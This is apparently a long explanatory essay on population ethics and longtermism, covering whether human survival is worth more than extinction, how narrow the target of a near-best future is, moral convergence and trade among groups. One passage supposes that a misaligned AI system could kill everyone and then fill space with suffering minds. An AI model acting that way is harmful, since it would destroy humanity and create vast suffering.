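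He also rejects the idea of surviving first and deciding later whether the future is worth having. That plan assumes that our descendants will use their options well, which pessimists doubt. And once self-replicating probes are spreading through space, it may be impossible to stop them. He grants that surviving civilisations can take more forms than extinct ones, which is some reason to keep the possibilities open.

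MacAskill accepts part of the case for giving suffering extra weight. In draft work, he estimates that bads deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods, after allowing for uncertainty between moral theories. That weighting would make survival worse than extinction in the invented example, with an expected value between −0.2 and −1.4. But he suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, because he expects people to miss opportunities for good much more often than they create bads.

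The example's result depends heavily on that expectation. Keep the chance of a good future at 60%, but suppose that only 2% of surviving futures are bad and 38% are worthless. Survival is then worth between +0.4 and +0.52, even with MacAskill's weights. Replacing every bad future with a worthless one would gain between 0.08 and 0.2, while replacing every worthless future with a good one would gain 0.38. With the original 20% chance of a bad future, the first change would gain between 0.8 and 2, and the second only 0.2.

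MacAskill also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. Many people who work on them have concluded that they are "clueless", meaning they can't tell whether their actions help or harm in the long run. MacAskill is far from certain about the ranking, and says s-risks might be the top priority for someone with different values or a different view of what can be done.

### Why few pessimists favour extinction

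Few people in this debate accept that we should bring about extinction if survival has negative expected value. They can reject that conclusion and remain pessimistic, because killing everyone would be mass murder, which most moral views forbid even for the sake of good consequences. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen takes seriously the arguments that could make extinction seem desirable, but he thinks we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

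Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint. In the example, survival is worth −0.2 if w is 4 but +0.2 if w is 2, so someone who is evenly split between the two and willing to average them should value it at zero. Nobody can be confident that their own weight is right, and an extinction caused by mistake could not be reversed.

The need for cooperation is another reason to try to improve the future rather than seek extinction. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so a group that worked for extinction would turn nearly everyone against it and discredit efforts to prevent suffering. People who hope for a vast and happy civilisation usually want to prevent torture and cruelty too. They can agree to protect powerless minds without giving up much of their own plans, and in return, those who worry most about suffering can support efforts to prevent extinction or leave them to others.

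Human extinction might not reduce suffering. As *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out, wild animals would go on suffering if humans disappeared and left nature intact, and perhaps only humans could ever help them. A commenter on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* imagines "cosmic rescue missions" in which a more compassionate civilisation ends suffering elsewhere in the universe, though another commenter doubts that humanity would be good enough or advanced enough to carry them out. If a misaligned AI system killed everyone, it might then settle space and create minds that suffer. Tomasik and Gloor have both compared how much suffering aligned and unaligned AI would cause, and Anthis considers it extremely unclear which would cause more.

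## How hard a near-best future is to reach

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend the first premise behind MacAskill's low estimate of Flourishing, that near-best futures are a small target. They consider the futures open to humanity if it survives, and suppose that nobody tries harder than people do now to bring about the best outcome for its own sake. A future is "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future. They call a theory of value "fussy" if it implies that very few of these futures, say under 1%, would be mostly-great, and "easygoing" if it implies that many different futures would be.

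Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by comparing gambles. The best feasible future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50% chance of the best one and a 50% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. If a peaceful, free and happy future is worth only 10% of the best feasible one, then an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of the happy one. Most people would find this absurd, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that the fussy view isn't obvious. But their claim is about which prospect is better, so someone could accept it and still think it wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

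### Moral catastrophes, past and present

Since farming began, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals and prisoners of war with great cruelty. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame the moral beliefs of the time rather than a lack of resources, and add that even the victims often didn't see these practices as wrong. They think we are living through a moral catastrophe too, meaning a large loss of value, regardless of who is to blame. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

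People who care little about animals can name other catastrophes. Many religious believers think most of the world follows the wrong faith. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality.

These examples are good evidence that a society can become rich and still waste its opportunities. They are weaker evidence that the world falls far short by any particular standard, because the complaints partly contradict one another and nobody accepts them all. But they suggest that if one of these moralities is correct, a society run by followers of another could easily miss most of what matters.

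Someone could also agree that today's world is badly flawed but expect wealth and technology to fix it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person with severe chronic pain whose life is otherwise good. If doctors found a cure, that person's life would soon be close to ideal. In the same way, an "easygoing liberal" might think a future is mostly-great once everyone is rich and free to live as they like.

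### Flaws in a common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the common-sense utopia, a world that gives easygoing liberals everything they ask for, could still lose most of its possible value through choices its inhabitants might never regret.

A future might fall far short of the best because it is too small. A flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system, but expanding doesn't make existing people better off, so they may see no reason to do it. A future might also have the wrong kind of population. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, vast numbers of moderately happy beings could be far better than a small number of very happy ones. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, so a future full of happy but very short digital lives could be worse than nothing.

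Theories of wellbeing also disagree much more about the future than about the present. Hedonists think only good and bad experiences matter. Objective list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, while preference theorists care about whether people get what they want. Today all three recommend roughly the same things, because money, health and education help on any theory. But a mature civilisation could design minds that feel constant bliss and have no friends, knowledge or independence. A hedonist might consider a future full of such minds nearly ideal, while an objective list theorist might consider it almost worthless.

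Digital minds raise a further problem even if none of them suffer. If people own them like software, their lives may be much worse than they could have been. If they get full voting rights, humans may lose power to them, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. Deciding what to do with space is similarly difficult. If people can claim whatever they reach first, a few of them may end up with nearly everything, but if everyone gets an equal share, much of it may go to people who squander it. Leaving most of space untouched would be a terrible waste on some views and the only acceptable choice on others.

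A society could also be too impatient. A footnote in MacAskill's collected edition of the essays imagines two theories that agree on what makes a single year good, except that one discounts each later year by 2%. The discounting theory would approve of a gain in 2100 that cost a quarter as much in every year from 2250 onwards. Over a million years, the losses would be about 250,000 times the gain. (The footnote sets the yearly loss at half the gain, but a 2% discount rate isn't high enough to justify that.)

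Without saying which of these choices are right, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral views would accept. How worrying this is depends on how sure you are of your own view. A convinced hedonist, for example, has no reason to fear a future without art, but should worry that people will spend the galaxy's resources on art.

### Multiplying the factors

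A single flaw can do this much damage if the value of the future is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are ten independent factors, and a civilisation reaches 80% of the ideal on each. Its value is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11% of the ideal. To be mostly-great it would need about 93% on every factor, and to be near-best about 99%.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected average score across the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but their expected product is 2⁻ᴺ for N factors, or about 0.03 for five.

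This result depends on multiplying the factors and treating them as independent. The table uses the same five factors but changes these assumptions. It treats the future at the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible one.

| How the factors combine | Expected value | Best feasible future | Expected value as a share of the best | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.64 | 5% | 0.6% |
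| Perfectly correlated, multiplied | 0.17 | 1.00 | 17% | 13% |
| Independent, averaged | 0.50 | 0.92 | 55% | 62% |

If the factors are independent and we multiply them, the theory is fussy by the 1% standard. If a society that does well on one factor does equally well on the rest, mostly-great futures are about twenty times as likely. If strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another, most futures are mostly-great.

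Multiplication is clearly right for some factors. On the total view, value is the number of beings multiplied by their average wellbeing, so an enormous population that feels nothing has no value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give the example of a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to the median than to that of the people with the best lives. But such a life isn't worth zero, so the example supports a weaker model in which a flaw can greatly reduce value without eliminating it. If no factor could fall below 0.5, the expected value with five factors would be 0.24 instead of 0.03.

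The factors are also unlikely to be independent, since a society that thinks carefully and tolerates disagreement would probably do better on population ethics, digital minds and the use of space. The model explains well how a future could look excellent and still fall far short, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that is until we know which factors multiply and how closely they are linked.

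Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest why a near-best future might seem closer than it is. People often think one more thing would make their lives almost perfect, then raise their expectations once they have it. We may make the same mistake about society. But people who have raised their expectations might undervalue what they have achieved, so their later judgement isn't necessarily more accurate than their earlier one.

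### Theories without an upper limit

On a linear theory, using twice as many resources equally well produces twice as much value, and each region of space and time contributes separately to the total. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, assuming nobody else would have used the other galaxies well.

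Even a civilisation that controlled all the galaxies would fall short of a mostly-great future if it used them at 40% of the best possible efficiency. Linear theories are therefore fussy if the best way to use resources is more than twice as good as almost all the ways people are likely to use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best use is probably much more than twice as good. They point out that a few cases far exceed the rest in many other areas, including wealth, city size, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes.

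They mention theories on which value grows faster than resources, but consider these very implausible and even fussier than linear ones.

### How much better the best use could be

*Beyond Existential Risk* examines a more extreme claim, called the extremity of the best. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If hedonism is true, valorium might be a computer that generates pleasure as efficiently as physics allows. They then compare the average efficiency of two groups of resource uses. The first group contains the likely uses that have positive value, excluding any that are at least 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. The second contains uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the very best. Extremity of the best is true if the first group's average is less than a thousandth of the second's.

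They warn against arguing for it from the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. This doesn't show that almost everything a future civilisation makes will be worthless, because that depends on how people are likely to use resources. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a car, but General Motors still makes cars. Moorhouse and MacAskill come close to this mistake when they support their claim about efficiency partly by noting that most possible uses of resources have essentially no value.

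Efficiency can be negative, because people can use resources to create suffering. It also has a ceiling if value depends on conscious experience and experience depends on computation, since physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. Extremely high and low efficiencies are more likely because some people will try to do as much good as possible and a few may try to do as much harm as possible.

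The best evidence for extreme differences comes from people's reports of their own experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky described the bliss of his epileptic seizures as worth ten years of life. In a survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy (2023), respondents compared their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios.

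Taken literally, these answers imply that intensity varies enormously. Suppose the intensity of experiences follows a Pareto distribution, so the chance of exceeding a level x is proportional to x⁻ᵅ. The chance that someone's most intense experience is at least twice as intense as the next is then 2⁻ᵅ. If that chance is more than half, α is below 1, and the average intensity would be infinite unless intensity had a ceiling. More likely, people use "twice as intense" loosely, or a few memorable experiences don't follow a neat curve. Intensity also isn't the same as value, and a ratio of two is far smaller than a ratio of a thousand.

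Research on perception suggests smaller differences. Under a Weber-Fechner law, the strength of a sensation is proportional to the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each tenfold increase in the stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation. Our perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows this law, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. But the law may apply only within one kind of experience. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a parent with newborn twins may feel less than twice the joy of a parent with one baby, although holding either baby could be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

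People's choices between gambles also count against extreme differences. In straw polls, MacAskill and Assadi found that people generally wouldn't accept a gamble with a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They admit that people might refuse simply because they don't want to die, so they offer two choices that avoid this problem. In both, one option is ten years in which every moment is as good as the best of your life so far.

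- In one choice, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neutral overall.
- In the other, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years.

Most people would probably take the guaranteed ten good years, or at least be unsure. This suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. But they may be unable to imagine how good an experience could be. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, which would explain why humans evolved to feel terrible pain much more easily than rapturous joy. Minds with a different history might feel joy as intense as our worst pain.

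All of this evidence assumes hedonism. It is even harder to say whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset, or how to compare the satisfaction of beings with very different desires. MacAskill and Assadi are therefore agnostic about extremity of the best. Their agnosticism doesn't undermine the claim that linear theories are fussy, which requires a much smaller gap between the likely and best uses of resources. If likely uses were a tenth as good as the best, extremity of the best would be false, but a civilisation that used every galaxy in those ways would still miss 90% of the possible value.

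### Theories with an upper limit

Near-best futures could be easier to reach if there is a limit to how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi write such theories as

V = f(total wellbeing)

where f always increases but never exceeds some maximum. One example is the function tanh, which levels off at 1. If we take the wellbeing in one common-sense utopia as our unit, a single utopia is worth tanh(1), or 0.76, and two are worth 0.96. One solar system is then enough for a mostly-great future, two are enough for a near-best one, and the rest of the universe adds almost nothing.

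This fits common intuitions about gambles. MacAskill and Assadi can't think of any future so good that they would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A linear theory would favour the gamble if the better future consisted of a few thousand such utopias. But refusing the gamble shows only that a common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1% of the better future. To show that a common-sense utopia is mostly-great, people would also have to refuse a 50% chance of the better future and a 50% chance of extinction. Many probably would, but perhaps because they are cautious or think it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives.

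A limit on value also avoids some paradoxes about small probabilities. In the St Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who values prizes without limit should pay any price to play. If value has a maximum, no prize justifies a high price when the chance of winning it is small enough.

However, if f applies to the whole universe, what we should do today depends on how well life went in ancient societies and how many happy aliens there are. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd. They also argue that such a theory would be linear in practice. If the universe already contains a vast amount of wellbeing, we can change the total only slightly, and a smooth f is nearly linear over such a small range.

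That second argument works if the curve f bends so gradually that everything humanity could ever do covers only a short stretch of it. It fails for tanh with our choice of unit, because a second common-sense utopia adds at most about a quarter as much value as the first, however much wellbeing the rest of the universe contains. The theory then remains easygoing, although everything we do adds very little value if the universe already contains a great deal of wellbeing.

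The other option is to cap the value of the difference humanity makes, ignoring everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a theory can rank action A above action B even when B is at least as likely as A to bring the universe up to any given level of goodness, and more likely to bring it up to some levels.

A theory with a limit on value also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. If it applies f to each separately, a tiny proportion of suffering can be disastrous. For example, a civilisation might span 10²² star systems and use one part in 10²² of its resources to create suffering. If f is tanh, the good things are worth almost exactly 1 and the bad things, which fill the equivalent of one star system, are worth −0.76, so the total is only 0.24. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to today's world spending a minute fraction of a cent on bad things. With their figure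 of $400 trillion for global wealth, that fraction is about four millionths of a cent.

If the theory instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying f, the same civilisation is worth almost 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept only this kind of theory as easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out some number of happy galaxies, so the future is worth 0. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star would then make the future mostly-great.

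### When there is no limit to how bad things can get

A lower limit on value is much harder to defend than an upper one. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which huge numbers of beings fill the solar system and live long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can accept this future or use a technology that might bring a painless end before the suffering starts, but that will multiply the number of victims by ten if it fails. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if it has more than a 90% chance of working. (The paper states the condition as a chance below 10%, apparently swapping the probabilities of success and failure.) With tanh, the original future could already be so close to the lower limit that multiplying its victims by ten would hardly matter, and the decision-maker should use the technology even if it has only a small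 chance of working.

Now suppose that value has an upper limit but no lower one. A common-sense utopia is worth nearly the maximum, which we can call 1, and a hellish solar system is worth −1. The best possible future is still worth about 1, but one that fills all 10²² reachable star systems with suffering is worth −10²². If q is the chance of this worst future and the other futures are all near the maximum, survival has an expected value of about

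1 − q × 10²²

This is negative if q is greater than 1 in 10²². Even a one in a quadrillion chance of the worst future would make the expected value about −10 million. Nobody could confidently rule out a risk that small, so the theory implies that extinction would be better than survival. Giving suffering extra weight leads to a milder version of this conclusion, but this theory implies it even for someone who thinks a good solar system exactly balances a bad one.

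MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a reason to doubt the theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that even if the theory is right, extinction might not be better if aliens would then settle our part of the universe and were more likely than we are to create a terrible future.

### Uncertainty between theories, and replies to critics

Few people are certain which of these theories is right. Someone might give equal credence to a theory with no limits, one with limits above and below, and one with only an upper limit. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first theory and 0.8 on each of the other two. The average is 0.53, which is just enough to count as a mostly-great future.

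But taking this average means assuming that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three theories. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone who learned this should have given the unlimited theory less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions with known stakes, such as whether to save a particular number of people. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that absurd. On the methods they prefer, the best futures matter more if value is unlimited, so an undecided person should lean towards fussiness. They also mention an objection, which they link to a post by Larks, that someone with an unlimited theory should care most about possible universes where far more value is achievable, and so should have little influence over what we do in this one.

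The method used to compare theories can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two plans. The safe plan has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The riskier plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Taking a simple average strongly favours the safe plan, and equalising the variance of the theories favours it slightly. Matching the theories in pairs where they seem to agree strongly favours the riskier plan. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which plan is better.

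In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, one author grants that some rival views are "not totally doomed", and warns that measuring futures as fractions of the best can make a good future sound barren. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one could be our own world with all the pain and harm removed, and people living there would have every reason to be glad of it.

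One critic who works on AI alignment doubted that the answers matter yet. The critic argued that if well-intentioned people control the first very powerful AI systems, they can take their time working out what is best, so the priority now is to make sure such people are in charge. MacAskill replied that he thinks the questions do matter, but that the work is exploratory and it isn't yet clear how much anyone can do with it. The critic's plan would work even if very few possible futures are near-best, as long as the people in charge look for one and act on what they find.

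## Whether surviving societies would correct their own mistakes

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that we might reach a near-best future even if very few possible futures are near-best, because people might aim for one, as engineers aim to build aircraft that fly. People might work out what is best and correct earlier mistakes on the way there. MacAskill once thought that, if we survive, we should expect less than 1% of the possible value. Arguments like these raised his estimate to about 10%, and after studying them further he settled on 5–10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) adds that people would have to try really hard to reach such a future.

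However, Beckstead points out that if values or social norms change, later generations may see nothing wrong with something we would want them to fix. They might then leave it alone even if they were able to fix it.

### The basin of attraction

Bostrom remarked to Beckstead that good enough civilisations may over time approach the best possible track. *Beyond Existential Risk* interprets this to mean, for example, that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%. The paper compares this to a planet's gravity, where an object that passes close enough falls into orbit or hits the planet, and any other object escapes. If civilisations behave like this, Dichotomy is true.

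In an extreme version of this view, nearly all surviving civilisations end up much the same. Either moral insight or cultural evolution could cause this, though cultural evolution might not produce a good society. According to the paper, evolutionary pressure would probably not be strong enough to do this, because future people should understand it well enough to coordinate against it.

An immortal dictator who controls the whole world is a harder case for the extreme version. Evolution wouldn't constrain him, so his society would depend on what he wanted. He might learn what is good and not care. He might also avoid learning it, to keep his present aims from changing before he achieved them. Less powerful people could protect their aims too, by committing their resources to a fixed purpose before anyone could talk them out of it. Even so, a surprising number of people who read drafts of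 Forethought's essay thought a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering what is valuable and bringing it about.

The example shows that survival doesn't guarantee convergence, but not that convergence is unlikely. To judge how likely it is, we need to know how most people with power would change their minds and what they would do afterwards.

### Convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational

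Forethought's term "WAM-convergence" (widespread, accurate and motivational convergence) means that most people with power come to hold the right moral view and care enough to act on it. The essay is about whether to expect this under reasonably good conditions, in which nothing makes a great future impossible for people who want one. For readers who doubt that any moral view is objectively right, MacAskill suggests substituting the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

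The motivation has to be a desire to do whatever is best, which philosophers call wanting to do good *de dicto*. People with this desire have a reason to look for their own moral mistakes. Someone who helps the poor wants to do good *de re* if she believes that this is the best thing to do, but would carry on even if she learned that something else was better.

One reason for optimism is that people already agree about a lot. Nearly everyone values health and freedom, and many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But this agreement may end once everyone has plenty, just as theories of wellbeing that give similar advice today would give different advice in a mature civilisation.

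Social pressure also produces some of the agreement. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the United States government pressed the Church to end it. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they reflect more. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes that reflection is at least partly a random walk. If good arguments pull everyone the same way, more reflection will bring people closer together.

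Moral progress may be only weak evidence of such a pull. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and women's rights, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democratic. But modern values shaped our own, so we would probably approve of them whatever they were. The trend might also have depended on luck. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, authoritarian values might now be spreading instead.

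Progress is also patchier by some standards than by others. A total utilitarian might regard the move to smaller families as an enormous loss. If the fertility rate in the United States had never fallen below four children per woman, over a billion people would now live there.

Even real progress may have depended on victims pushing for it, which won't help with the remaining problems. Groups that suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and organising. Chickens can't do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them every day. The powerless digital minds that worry Anthis couldn't do it either if engineers designed them never to complain, and people who never come into existence can't object to being left out.

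### What advanced AI could add

Moral disagreement might persist mainly because ethics is too hard for human brains. Forethought quotes Bostrom's comparison of our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes and obvious errors of reasoning. It could also run billions of simulations for each person to show what views they would reach after millions of years of reflection from different starting points.

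People might not want to act on the results of ethical reflection. Politicians tend to pick advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, rather than whether it is wrong. Similarly, someone might ask an AI adviser to reason only within a particular religion, or to put the interests of biological humans first whatever the arguments. Forethought also gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You may suspect that after countless years of reflection you would spend the money on someone else, but you would probably still buy the present.

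Your reflective self could try to explain its reasons, but an argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought might not persuade you in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Nobody has ever received such advice, so we can only guess how people would respond, but few people today act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn more.

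### With and without moral truths

Forethought's main argument against WAM-convergence is that it is unlikely whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange, and might require them to do things they don't want to do. On some theories, believing an act is wrong necessarily gives you some motivation to avoid it. People might then avoid learning the truth, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. On other theories, you can believe an act is wrong without being any less inclined to do it. Everyone might then agree about what is right without acting on it.

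If there are no objective moral truths, what is right for you might be whatever you would prefer after ideal reflection, so what people want and what morality requires may be much closer together. But different people could reach different conclusions after reflecting. Two people who both became classical utilitarians might still disagree about which experiences are best and which brains or computers produce them most efficiently. There may be a vast range of possible experiences that no human has had. Forethought compares relying on shared human preferences here to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their present values.

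This part of the argument assumes that near-best futures are a narrow target. If an easygoing theory is right, people could disagree about the ideal experience and still produce a future they all consider excellent.

### Whether pooling evidence would produce agreement

One contrary argument is that people who are uncertain about morality would come to agree. If several people want to do what is best but are unsure what that is, each person's opinion is evidence for the others. Mathematical results called agreement theorems show that, under certain conditions, rational people who know one another's opinions can't keep disagreeing. As these people pooled their evidence, they would come to assign similar probabilities to each moral theory and so favour similar futures.

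This works only for *de dicto* motives. If you want to help chickens and someone else wants to help cows, you can share every fact you know and still want different things. The standard theorems also assume that people start with the same priors (the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence). People with different moral intuitions may not, and it is unclear what evidence would lead them to agree.

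Surviving societies could also agree with each other and still be wrong, because people who share a bias could all converge on the same mistake. If every surviving society ended up with the same mistaken view, the future might be bad, but people today would have little influence over how bad it was, which matters for choosing priorities.

### The argument from wealth

Another reason for optimism is that people may become so rich that they run out of selfish things to buy. *Beyond Existential Risk* represents a person's preferences as

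U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is spending on yourself and y is spending on moral aims. Each extra unit of x adds less to f than the one before, while g rises roughly in proportion to y. Economists call preferences of this kind quasilinear.

For example, take

U = 100 ln x + 0.001y

If you have already spent x units on yourself, spending one more on yourself adds 100/x, while spending it on moral aims always adds 0.001. The two are equal when x is 100,000, so you spend your first 100,000 units on yourself and everything after that on moral aims. Someone with 50,000 units gives nothing, someone with 200,000 gives half, and someone with a billion gives 99.99%. If the moral preference were a hundred times weaker, someone with a billion would still give 99%.

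The formula doesn't measure whether the moral aims are good. As *Beyond Existential Risk* points out, people might spend their fortunes building endless temples to their favourite god. Some selfish wants can also never be fully satisfied. A person could value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or always want to collect more galaxies. If we add a term 0.002z for such a want, our owner spends 50,000 units on ordinary comforts, everything else on z, and nothing on moral aims. When wants are exactly linear, the owner spends all the remaining money on the strongest one, even if it is only slightly stronger than the next.

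Competition can have the same effect. Someone who wants to be the richest person in the world could stop accumulating wealth once they had succeeded, but if many people want this, none of them can stop without risking being overtaken.

Billionaires already have far more than they need, so their giving is some evidence of whether wealth alone makes people generous. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. These figures don't suggest that it does, but they are only weak evidence, because billionaires may be reinvesting the rest and could give some of it away later.

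Christiano expected influence to pass gradually to those who care most about the distant future. Crawford raised the risk that fanatics win. Others may also make the most important decisions before those who care most about the distant future gain enough influence.

Self-interest may not be enough to make the future good, even though it often benefits others. Adam Smith observed that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner because it serves their own interests, and the world has become much richer although few people were trying to enrich it. But self-interest gives people little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and may give them a reason to create digital servants whose lives are bad. The best experiences might also be available only to minds very different from ours, so nobody would seek them out of self-interest.

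### How trade could help a minority

In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom hoped for a civilisation that could settle moral questions where possible and find mutually beneficial compromises where it couldn't. Forethought thinks compromise is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. Compromise requires only a minority to hold the right view and act on it, perhaps as few as one in a million people, weighted by power.

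Moral trade could let a small group get much of what it wants when others care less about those things. In the same way, a rich collector could acquire most of the Roman coins that bear Julius Caesar's portrait while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most sellers care less about the coins than he does. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the small group could take all the other reachable galaxies. Both would get almost everything they wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could also pay others to treat those minds well, as long as good treatment cost little.

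Groups with different values can sometimes share the same resources. Hedonists might want bliss while another group wants wisdom, and together they could create beings who have both. If such beings were 90% as good as the ideal on each view, each group would get 90% of what it wanted, compared with 50% if they divided the resources equally. AI systems could help find and enforce such deals.

Trade works less well when both sides want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. No single act can worship both gods, so Annie has more to gain from trading with Claudia, even though she and Bob seem more alike.

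This is a serious problem if the right moral view is linear, meaning that twice the resources can produce twice the value. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists' share of the people with roughly linear preferences is about ten times their share of the whole population. If 1 person in 1,000 is an altruist and everyone has equal power, altruists would control about 1% of the resources held by people with linear preferences. They would control half of those resources only if 1 person in 20 were an altruist, and their moral views would also have to be right.

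### Threats and concentrated power

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Bob is worse off whether he gives in or refuses. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

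Carrying out threats could destroy much of the future's value. Suppose that 5% of resources go to carrying out threats, that bads count ten times as much as goods, and that all other resources produce as much good as possible. The future is then worth 45% of the best possible future (95% − 50%), which is too little to be mostly-great. If the share rises to 10%, the value falls to −10%. Forethought isn't sure that different groups would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because spreading knowledge of threats could make them more likely.

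The table gives Forethought's judgement of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future on different theories of value.

| Theory of value | If people prevent threats | If people carry out some threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, bads subtracted from goods first, similar weights | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, bads subtracted from goods first, bads weigh much more | Likely | Unlikely |
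| Upper limit, goods and bads counted separately | Likely | Unlikely, and perhaps worth nothing or less |
| No upper limit, similar weights | Unlikely unless groups can share resources | Uncertain, and unlikely unless groups can share resources |
| No upper limit, bads weigh much more | Unlikely unless groups can share resources | Unlikely |

Because some theories are so easy to satisfy, Forethought recommends reserving at least a small share of resources for them. This would take very little away from the other theories.

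Trade also fails if nobody with the right values has anything to trade. If 1 person in 1,000 would come to hold those values, and the people in power were a random sample, a group of ten rulers would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include one. MacAskill sets aside the possibility of people with the right values winning by force, because he sees no reason to think they would be better at it than others.

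A wide distribution of power isn't enough either. Under majority rule, most people could ban something they cared little about, even if a minority considered it the most valuable thing in the universe. The timing of a bargain also matters, because someone with quasilinear preferences might now accept a comfortable life and leave distant galaxies to others. Once rich, they would want more galaxies and be much harder to satisfy.

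### Dividing the future among groups

If groups with different values each control part of space, the future could have almost any value between zero and the maximum. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this as an argument against Dichotomy. If groups with 30% of the resources use them in the best possible way and the rest produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible future. Raising those groups' share to 31% before space settlement begins would make the future one percentage point better, without preventing any existential catastrophe. Individuals might also split their resources between selfish and moral aims, which would produce more intermediate values.

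If there is a low upper limit on how good the future can be, even a small share of resources controlled by people with good values might be enough to reach it. But this works only if other groups don't create much that is bad, which matters even more if there is no limit to how bad the future can get.

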